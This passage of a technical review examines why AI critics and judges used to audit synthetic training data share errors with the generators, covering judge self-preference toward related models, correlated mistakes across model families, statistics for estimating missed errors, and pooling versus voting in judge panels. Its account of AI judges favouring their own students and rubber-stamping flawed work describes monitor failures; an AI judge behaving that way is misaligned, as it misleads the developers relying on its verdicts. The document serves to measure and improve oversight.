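The researchers then varied the relation between generator and judge, using only the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing.

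| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

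In the inheritance rows, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote the data for a second Mistral model, which GPT-4o then judged. The Gemini setup was the same. The extra step removed little of the bias, so GPT-4o doesn't become an independent critic when a developer replaces it as generator with a small model trained on its output. The judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker as well as more distantly related, so their weakness may explain part of the drop.

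The score rose with the share of the student's training data that came from the related generator, and the researchers saw no safe threshold. The score was much lower (5.2%) when the generator only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from.

The judges did not seem to recognise their students' writing. When Li and colleagues asked them whether their own student had written an answer, their accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, where guessing would give about 50%. A small text classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The students' answers therefore differ in detectable ways, and these differences may influence a judge even if it can't identify the source, so asking a critic whether it recognises the pipeline's text can't establish that the critic is independent.

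A better test is to have the critic and some unrelated judges assess the same items. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this for medical answers, comparing the rank that a model's own judge gives an answer with the average rank from outside judges. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality can't explain a difference between them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with gold judgements, which also reveals a bias that all the judges share, provided the gold judgements don't share it.

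Li and colleagues measured preferences between finished answers, not how often critics miss errors in training data, so a critic with a high leakage score could still catch most false claims.

### Models from one family

Models in a family usually share an architecture and much of their training data, so their mistakes should overlap even when none learned from another. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. Its main measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the answers a checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. This equals the original error rate minus the residual error rate, so the critic in the 10,000-item example has a gain of about 5.5 percentage points.

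Gains from checking were generally largest when the checker came from a different family and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Among checkers from other families, the gain fell as the checker's solutions became more similar to those of the model it checked. Whether the two models come from different companies is therefore a rough guide to the gain, and comparing their answers is a better one.

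Checks helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, and least with questions that depend on knowing facts. Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one, but recognising a wrong date takes much the same knowledge as supplying the right one.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a shared origin contributes to shared errors. On one public leaderboard, the average rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer was 42%. Coming from the same company raised that rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8, so these factors don't explain most of the agreement.

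### Models that learned from the same web

Kim and colleagues used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on that leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option. This avoids treating two good models as similar merely because both are usually right.

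On the first leaderboard, the models' average agreement on errors was 42%, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, it was 60%, compared with 33%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for each model's company and, where they knew it, its architecture.

Random choice is a low baseline, because question writers include wrong options meant to be tempting. Any two test-takers, including people, would pick some of the same ones.

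Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which also takes account of how much probability each model gives each option. Its formula is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models give the same answer and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the chance that two independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. If they actually give the same answer 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42. Zero means no more agreement than accuracy explains, and 1 means identical answers.

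The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, so the strongest models had the most similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the rise.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers caution that these are correlations, since they had no way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

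The overlap plausibly comes from developers training on much the same public web pages, but neither team traced particular errors to particular pages. Synthetic data from the same few models could have a similar effect, and so could mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of them, the key was mistaken or more than one option was right. These extreme cases don't suggest that faulty keys explain most of the agreement, but a near-unanimous error is a good reason to recheck the key.

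To test for this kind of blind spot, an auditor can collect claims that are common on the web but wrong according to a reliable record, such as a drug threshold that a guideline has since revised. The critic then judges the old and new versions of each claim separately. If critics from several companies all accept the old version, switching to another company's critic won't fix the problem. More generally, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that pairing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim (see "What agreement between checkers shows").

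### The same written instructions

A critic can also share a generator's errors because both follow the same instructions. If both prompts include an instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments, both models may reject the care that MeditronFO's clinicians wanted to protect. The critic's approval then shows only that the item follows the prompt.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two kinds of judge given identical criteria. Three of the judges are language models that reason before answering (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Rao and Callison-Burch expected such different designs to produce different mistakes. They tested all five on 5,003 judgements from seven public benchmarks with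 human labels, covering essays, chatbot replies and other text.

The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of items rated on a scale, for a total of 84 errors per model. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on Jev's errors, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. For the Decider, 218 of 252 (86.5%) did. To estimate how often independent judges would repeat these errors, the researchers counted how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. The estimates were 50.3% for Jev and 47.9% for the Decider. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong answer in 94.8% of verdicts and the Decider's in 79.8%.

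Confident errors are a selected sample. Across all of Jev's errors, repetition exceeded the prediction by 19 to 34 percentage points in six of the seven sets and by 9 points in the other, a set of essays by English learners.

The written criteria may be partly responsible. The judges read the researchers' versions, while the human raters had used each benchmark's own instructions. On the learners' essays, the human raters used the top two levels 36.3% of the time, while Jev and the three language models each used them at most 4.2% of the time. If the raters followed a convention that the written criteria leave out, every model that follows those criteria will be too strict. However, the Decider received the same criteria, and when queried in one way, its labels matched the human labels about as often as the raters matched one another (51.0% against 51.4%).

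Some of the shared errors may be disputed labels. In the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. Nearly half of the essay labels fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. The Decider's main version scored essays an average of 0.46 of a level below those labels, but the gap disappears if the labels are rounded down instead.

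Shared training is another possible explanation. The Decider's training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the three judges, to label synthetic examples, though the developers don't say how many. Jev's training data is secret. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that all the models may read criteria too literally or be reluctant to give top marks, and say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

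When models disagree with the gold labels, one proposed experiment is to give the same criteria to people with no other training in the task. If those people make the same "errors" as the models, the instructions or the labels are at fault. If they agree with the gold labels, the cause is more likely something the models share. An auditor can run this experiment on a few dozen disputed items. The auditor could also write the critic's instructions from the experts' definition of an error, rather than from the generator's prompt, and see which verdicts change.

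### Gold labels made with a model's help

A shared error can also get into the gold labels. Suppose a dataset has 100 bad items and the critic catches 60. Experts then label the data after seeing suggestions from the same model, and they miss 30 of the 40 bad items that the critic missed. Only 70 items now count as bad, so the critic's measured recall is 60 out of 70, or 86%, when its true recall is 60%.

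The experiment on community discussions described earlier found this kind of effect, and Kim and colleagues found a similar distortion when one model's answers were used as the key for grading other models. The key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that produced it, especially models from the same company, because a shared wrong answer counted as right. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong when the key was wrong.

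Labels from a neutral model only partly solve this problem. For the subjective tasks in their study, Roytburg and colleagues took gold labels from models they were not testing. They acknowledge that such labels may contain other biases and recommend human labels instead.

Relying on a model's help is safer when the correct answer comes from a source other than the model. Jin and colleagues had a model decide whether each answer matched the dataset's reference answer, which is much easier than deciding whether it was medically correct. An expert who checked 100 of these decisions agreed with 98.

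An auditor can check whether model assistance has affected the gold labels by having experts relabel a random sample without seeing any model output, then comparing the critic's recall on the original and new labels.

### Liking the style or accepting the falsehood

A critic may pass a bad item because it favours the item's style. The quality classifiers showed this bias when they gave a tea review a higher score after it was rewritten in the style of an encyclopedia. A critic may also have learned the same falsehood that the item contains, such as an outdated drug dose, and will then accept it in any wording.

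Rewording answers can reduce a judge's preference for their style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing, removing distinctive style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting cut it to 9.8%. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing two words in an answer made judges less able to recognise their own text and less likely to prefer their own wrong answers.

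Paraphrasing doesn't always work, though. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers with human labels, where one answer in each pair came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often GPT-4's mistakes favoured that model than the other one. Paraphrasing left the gap about the same (17.8 points before, 18.7 after), while adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

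None of this corrects a false belief, since a paraphrased wrong dose is still wrong. Jin and colleagues had some success with a narrower check. Where a model's accepted answer differed from its second attempt, they turned the difference into a specific question about the image and had a fresh session answer it without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. The fresh session still used the same model, so it could help only where that model could see the relevant detail. Otherwise the critic needs outside information (see "Checks that do not depend on a model's reading of the item").

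An auditor can separate errors caused by style from those caused by a problem of knowledge or attention. The auditor takes matched true and false items from the pipeline, rewrites both in a neutral style, and compares how often the critic accepts them before and after. If the critic accepted 70% of the false items before and 40% after, with little change for the true ones, style accounted for about 30 percentage points. The remaining 40% are due to knowledge or attention, and more rewriting won't reduce them.

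### A provenance checklist

Developers' records won't reveal every connection. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, yet they knew of no public statement linking the two. An auditor should still collect the following, and treat a blank entry as a possible connection until a test suggests otherwise:

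- the name and version of every model that generated, rewrote, labelled or filtered the data, and of the model the critic was built from
- the models whose answers, scores or labels went into training the critic or the generator, including any smaller models in between
- the full instructions given to the generator, the critic and the people who made the gold labels, with any shared passages marked
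- what those people saw before giving their verdicts, and how many labels they made without seeing model output
- the critic's miss rate on the pipeline's errors and on other models' errors, measured with the source hidden and repeated whenever either model changes

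## What agreement between checkers shows

Because a provenance checklist often leaves some connections in doubt, many developers add a second critic, preferably from another company, and treat an item as sound if both critics accept it. How much this helps depends on *false agreement*, the share of bad items that both critics accept. A developer who investigates only disagreements will never find these items.

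### How many errors two critics both miss

For each bad item, write down 1 if a critic accepts it and 0 if the critic flags it. Each critic's average is then its miss rate, $p_1$ or $p_2$. Multiply the two critics' numbers for each item, and the average of the products is false agreement. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the error correlation, $\phi$, times the two standard deviations. For ones and zeros with average $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

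$$\text{false agreement} = p_1p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance if the errors were unrelated, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation between them.

The miss rates alone set limits on the result:

$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; \text{false agreement} \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

The number of bad items that two critics both accept can't exceed the number that the better critic accepts. If their miss rates add up to more than 100%, they must accept some of the same bad items.

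Suppose a dataset has 1,000 bad items and each of two critics finds 600 of them.

| | Unrelated errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 360 | 500 |
| Found by only one | 480 | 200 |
| Missed by both | 160 | 300 |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.58 |

Each critic has 60% recall in both columns, and with that recall they could both miss anywhere from 0 to 400 of the same items. If their errors are unrelated, the second critic catches 240 of the 400 items that the first one missed. If their errors are correlated as in the table, it catches only 100, so its recall is 25% on the items the developer needs it for.

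To measure the correlation, an auditor needs gold labels for bad items, including some that neither critic flagged. An auditor who finds bad items only by checking flags would count 700 in the right-hand column, none of them missed by both critics. The correlation would then be about −0.17, making the critics look slightly better than independent.

### Estimating the misses from the overlap

There is an old method for estimating how many errors two readers have both missed. Pólya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, considered two people who read the same proofs independently. If one finds $a$ misprints, the other finds $b$, and $c$ of these are the same, then the second reader caught a fraction $c/a$ of the first reader's finds. If that reader catches misprints at the same rate everywhere, the total is about

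$$\frac{ab}{c}$$

and, as Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, works out, the number that both readers missed is about

$$\frac{(a-c)(b-c)}{c}$$

Ecologists call the method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. Since the work of Eick and colleagues, software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

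The method works if the two critics' errors are unrelated. Each critic finds 600 errors, and 360 of these are the same, so the estimated total is 600 × 600 / 360 = 1,000. The critics have found 840 between them, which leaves 160. If their errors are correlated, they share 500 finds, and the estimate is 600 × 600 / 500 = 720. They have found 700 between them, so the developer would expect 20 remaining errors when there are 300.

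This can happen even if the critics have nothing in common. Suppose 600 of the bad items are easy and each critic catches 90% of them, while 400 are hard and each critic catches 15%. Suppose also that the critics' catches are independent within each group. Each critic still finds 600 items, and they share about 495. Both miss about 295, but the estimate is that 22 remain. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, raised this objection to an earlier model of proofreading, warning that its conclusions can be extremely misleading if some misprints are harder to spot than others.

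The experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* provides a test, because its 150 errors were planted and the true total is known. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had written the documents, found 56 errors when it reviewed them in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 of these were the same. Capture-recapture gives a total of about 102, which would leave 17 undiscovered. In fact both models missed 65. The error correlation was only about 0.31, so it doesn't take an extreme overlap to ruin the estimate. (The matching program may have missed some of Claude's finds, since it looked for Korean keywords and Claude wrote many of its reviews in English.)

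False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. In the 10,000-item example, each critic also flags 450 good items. A developer who counted raw flags instead of confirmed errors would have 1,050 from each critic, with perhaps 522 in common, and would estimate about 2,100 bad items. The estimate is also too high if each checker is less likely to find the errors that the other finds. When the errors are confirmed and the critics tend to miss the same ones, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

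### Contradictory claims

Gorbett and colleagues looked for evidence of shared errors that doesn't require gold labels. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews.

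The researchers obtained each model's verdicts in two ways. In the first, they asked the model whether a claim was true and measured the probability it gave to answering "Yes". In the second, they used a probe, a simple formula that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and predicts whether a claim is true. They fitted the probes to claims with known answers.

One label-free method pairs each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Both can't be true, so two models that accept both claims have accepted the same false claim, and this can be detected without knowing which claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the *consistency floor* because the models' rate of false agreement can't be lower.

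In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which the researchers call a flip. When both models flip, their answers are consistent, and without labels they look the same as two correct answers.

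Using the models' own answers, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. But these models answered "Yes" far too readily, which produces many contradictions. When the researchers raised the threshold so that the models accepted claims only as often as the probes did, the floor accounted for 30% to 78%, compared with 5% to 77% for the probes.

Under the stricter threshold, 8% to 37% of what two models agreed on was false in three of the datasets, and the floor alone could prove that 2% to 11% was false. That evidence is useful because it requires no labels. But a critic that rarely contradicts itself will have a low floor however often it is wrong, so a floor near zero is not reassuring. Two critics that have both learned an outdated drug dose will accept the old dose and reject the new one. The method misses this shared flip, which is the kind of inherited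 error an auditor most wants to find.

Unlabelled verdicts also cannot give a useful upper limit on false agreement between two models. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the only upper limit is the rate at which both models accept the same claim. They also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each model's error rate from patterns of agreement, and used the lower of the two models' rates as the limit. On film reviews, measured false agreement exceeded this limit for about two-thirds of model pairs. Like capture-recapture, the method assumes that errors are unrelated, so it can count a shared mistake as evidence that both models are right.

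An auditor who uses the floor has to write each pair of opposite claims so that they can't both be true. If both are true, two critics that accept both have made no error, and the floor is no longer guaranteed.

### Models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues then tested the usual advice to choose a second model from another family. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

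The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two critics each miss 20% of bad items, false agreement is 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. Even with no correlation, it would be 4%. Reducing both miss rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower false agreement to 6.8%, a bigger improvement than the change of family.

The expected benefit of mixing families also shrank because two of the five families had only one model each. Those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, mixing families lowered false agreement by about one point with the first kind of probe and made no difference with the second. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more by testing specific pairs than by checking who made the models.

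Choosing the pair of checkers with the lowest error correlation can lead to more false agreement. On the simple facts, that pair had 4.9% false agreement, while the best pair had 0.6%. On the questions about passages, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, which made so many more errors that they falsely agreed more often even though their errors were less correlated. A developer should therefore compare candidate pairs by their false agreement, measured on labelled items from the pipeline.

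Replacing the models' answers with probes gave a similar result. With both methods accepting claims equally often, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The correlation was no lower with probes, and nearly all of the drop came from the chance term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because the probes were more accurate.

Other work also finds that a model's family is a weak guide to which errors it shares with other models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated numerical quantities. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme values counted for less. Errors from models in the same family were not noticeably more alike than those from models in different families.

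### Ranking the items both critics accept

When two critics agree on thousands of items, a reviewer needs to know which to check first. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of both models to rank the claims the models agreed on by how likely each was to be a shared error. They measured the detector's performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random shared error above a random correct agreement. Guessing would score 0.5.

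The detector averaged 0.82 when its training and test claims came from the same dataset. On the simple facts, reviewing the top tenth of agreed claims would find 78% of the shared errors. On datasets it had not trained on, the detector averaged between 0.64 and 0.66, depending on the probe. For popular misconceptions, 40% of the claims at the top of its ranking were shared errors, compared with 36% expected in a random selection. For some model pairs, it did worse than guessing.

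The detector performed this well using only one model's activations, so it wasn't finding a pattern specific to shared mistakes. A probe trained to tell true claims from false ones did even better, at 0.90. A developer who has labels from the dataset under audit should therefore use them to build a more accurate critic, then apply it to the items on which the checkers agree.

The researchers also tested a method that needs no such labels, which ranks agreed claims by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. It scored 0.71 with one kind of probe and 0.77 with the other, better than a detector transferred from other datasets. It won't find errors that both critics are sure about, and these do occur. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer to a hard science question, both tended to be confident, though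 the comparison included only 12 such questions.

The models Gorbett and colleagues tested all judged fixed claims from existing datasets, not another model's output. Overlap could be greater when a critic is related to the model that wrote the data, for the reasons given in "How a critic comes to share the pipeline's errors". The models also answered without reasoning first, so the exact rates may not apply to critics that reason before judging.

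### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of nine AI judges provides. The judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from seven model families. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the most common label as correct.

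To convert correlation into a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey research. Nine people from one household give a pollster less information than nine strangers, and the formula estimates how many strangers they are worth. For $k$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$,

$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five judges would be worth 1.96. Adding more judges could never raise the total above $1/\bar\phi$, about 2.6, unless the new judges' errors were less correlated.

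All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items.

The panel also scored about the same as its best single judge, 72.0% compared with 71.8%. In two further language-inference tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A developer needs gold labels to know which judge is best, but more complex ways of combining the votes helped little, even when they used those labels. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

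These results may not fully apply to training data, because language inference has many borderline cases and Kohli deliberately included as many items with high human disagreement as with low. If 45 people out of 100 choose one label and 40 choose another, a judge that picks the second is hardly making a mistake. If nine models all read sentences more literally than the crowd, their shared interpretation would look like many shared errors.

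Kohli's other results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, which is better but still far from nine. On RewardBench, where each item involves choosing the better of two answers and has a fixed correct choice, it was worth 1.99. None of these tests involved finding faults in a pipeline's output, so a developer would need to recalculate the figure for their own panel and data.

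Effective votes measure a panel's redundancy, not its accuracy. The same panel was right 72% of the time on the main test and 92.7% on RewardBench, although it had slightly fewer effective votes on RewardBench. A redundant panel may be good enough if its members are good and the task is clear.

### Panels that did better

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a panel of models to check synthetic labels for online shopping. Each label said whether a product's text supported a claim about it, such as that a laptop stand was silver. Seven models from different companies each judged 12,726 products with three different prompts, giving 21 verdicts per product. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 verdicts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, not much more than Kohli's nine were.

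But an expert who reviewed 100 of the unanimous items that matched the original label overturned none of them. By the rule of three, up to about 3% could still be wrong, which is clearly below the 9% in Kohli's test. The task probably explains much of the difference, since the evidence is in the product text and a judge needs little outside knowledge. The expert also overturned 12 of 300 items where the panel was split but the majority agreed with the original label.

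Scarinci and colleagues also report that the panel was more accurate than any single judge. That comparison favours the panel, because the researchers had accepted 89% of the labels as correct because the panel's majority agreed with them. On those items, a judge that was right when the majority was wrong would have been marked wrong. More convincingly, three models with one prompt each were right more often than one model with three prompts (91.8% against 89.9%), so varying the model helped more than varying the wording.

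Another favourable result comes from AEGIS, a system in which seven AI agents handle software tickets under about 7,150 lines of instructions. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes how Claude models audited those instructions, which Claude had also written. To test whether Claude overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes, Calboreanu planted five defects in a separate 114-line specification and had models from four companies audit it three times each.

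GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five defects every time. Grok 4.3 always missed an outdated reference. Claude Opus 4.8 missed a mismatch between two files in one of its three runs. The models' misses didn't overlap, which Calboreanu takes as direct evidence against a shared blind spot in this test.

The result shows that models from different companies can miss different defects, but the test was very small. A panel that misses up to 45% of such defects could plausibly still catch five out of five. Either of the two best models alone would have done as well as the whole panel. In an earlier trial, a smaller Gemini model missed the same mismatch that Claude had missed. No other company's model audited the real AEGIS instructions, where an unknown shared error would matter most.

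The audit of the real instructions suggests that changing what a critic sees can expose new errors. Over nine rounds, Claude found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. All five mismatches between one agent's data format and another's turned up in round four or later, after Calboreanu had begun giving Claude several files at once. Claude could not have found these mismatches by rereading one file. The zero in the final round shows only that Claude found no more defects.

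Changing how a critic works may help too. *Theoria* (2026) compares a verifier that checks each step of a solution with two judges that assess the solution as a whole. At least one of the three made an error on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only 2 of these.

### Pooling flags or taking a vote

A developer with several critics has to decide how many flags are enough to reject an item. Pooling rejects an item if any critic flags it, while voting rejects it only if most of them do. The table shows the results of each rule for three critics with unrelated errors, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

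| Rule | Recall if each critic catches 60% | Recall if each critic catches 25% | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic alone | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| Reject on any flag | 94% | 58% | 14.3% |
| Reject on two flags or more | 65% | 16% | 0.7% |

A majority vote improves recall only if each critic catches more than half of the bad items. Below that, the critics that miss an error usually outnumber those that catch it. Voting is much better at removing false alarms, because most critics accept most good items. Correlation between the critics' errors weakens both effects. In the earlier example with two critics, pooling leaves 160 errors if their misses are unrelated and 300 if the correlation is 0.58.

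Many real critics catch fewer than half of the errors they check for. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback that AI tutors had written on students' programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but flagged less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid items. Rejecting every item that at least four models flagged caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones, but the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

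Pooling checks gave a more encouraging result on mathematical proofs. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a proof several times, first as a whole and then in smaller parts, and rejects it as soon as any reading finds an error. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of sound proofs accepted from 92% to 86%. Repeating the check and taking a majority vote made almost no difference.

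Some of those apparent false alarms identified real errors that the human graders had missed. The researchers examined 20 apparently sound proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected and found a critical error in 10 and a minor one in 6. For the weaker model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense. Before pooling flags, a developer should check a sample of the extra ones in the same way.

Pooling can produce mostly false alarms when bad items are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests systems that look for made-up citations. Those that flagged a citation whenever any search failed to find a match caught 97% to 99% of the fakes, compared with 82% for a cautious rule-based checker. But they also flagged 43% to 48% of genuine citations, compared with 5% for the cautious checker. If 2% of citations are fake, about one flag in 24 would be correct, compared with one in four for the cautious checker.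 Some of the false alarms occurred because databases were temporarily unavailable, and pooling rejects a citation whenever that happens.

Voting works best when the critics are about equally good. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) found voting more consistent than two alternatives across 26 tasks, but it came last or second to last on four tasks where the verifiers rejected most of the good layouts. In a vote, weaker critics can also outvote a strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on a multiple-choice test, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models answering, some of those correct answers were probably lucky.

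For cheap synthetic data, where losing good items matters little, pooling is usually the better rule. If each item is expensive, the developer can pool the flags, then have people review the flagged items and remove the false alarms. The choice of second model still matters. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be chance, so much of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer.

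A developer can also use different rules for different faults. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a panel of three judges that label each point in a legal answer with a colour. If any judge labels a point red, it stays red. Otherwise, the majority decides. This design did best of the four tested. For medical training data, a similar rule might reject an item if any critic reports an unsafe dose, but reject a question as ambiguous only if two critics agree.

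## Checks that do not depend on a model's reading of the item

If every critic has learned an outdated drug dose as correct, looking up the dose in the current guideline will expose the error, but adding another critic won't. Running code, checking a proof, comparing an answer with a reliable key and searching a list of known bad items can also catch errors that all the critics miss. These checks usually take more work to set up than a prompt, and they make mistakes too. Because they examine one item at a time, they also miss faults that show up only in the dataset as a whole or in a model trained on it.

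### Giving the critic a worked solution

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, trained the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own critiques to make it a better critic of mathematics. When the model had only the solution it was judging, it tended to approve wrong steps, which the researchers call rubber-stamping. They then also gave it a correct solution to the same problem. The model first identified the key ideas in the correct solution, then checked the solution it was judging step by step. The researchers left the correct solutions out of the training examples, so the finished critic works without them.

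The table compares critics trained each way on the same problems. The first measure is how often the critic's corrected solution reached the right answer. The second also requires the critic to find the first wrong step, and balances its results on flawed and sound solutions.

| Critic | Corrected solution is right | Finds the first error (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.0% | 37.8% |
| Trained on critiques written without a reference | 55.1% | 38.7% |
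| Trained on critiques written with a reference | 58.3% | 45.1% |

Training without references barely improved the critic's ability to find errors. A third version, trained on bugs that the model had planted itself, fell to 49.0% on the first measure. Tang and colleagues found that those bugs were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic mistakes and confused variables. This is another reason not to let a model plant its own test errors.

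A reference also lets the critic reject a wrong solution without finding the error. Qwen sometimes approved every step of a wrong solution and then rejected the final answer because it differed from the reference. To remove such critiques, the team had Qwen judge its own corrected solutions, this time without a reference, and kept only the critiques whose corrections passed.

The improvement was smallest on Qwen's own solutions, where an auditor would most want it. The rate of successful corrections rose only from 61.7% to 62.9% on these, compared with a rise from 39.7% to 50.0% on deliberately flawed solutions. There was less room to improve on Qwen's solutions, since OpenAI's stronger o1-mini reached only 65.8%. Still, a critic that learned from references doesn't necessarily catch its own model's mistakes without them.

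When a reference exists, it is better to use it during the audit, so that the critic only has to decide whether an answer matches it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a verifier that worked without references. Its recall fell from 68% to 17% as the model it was checking got stronger.

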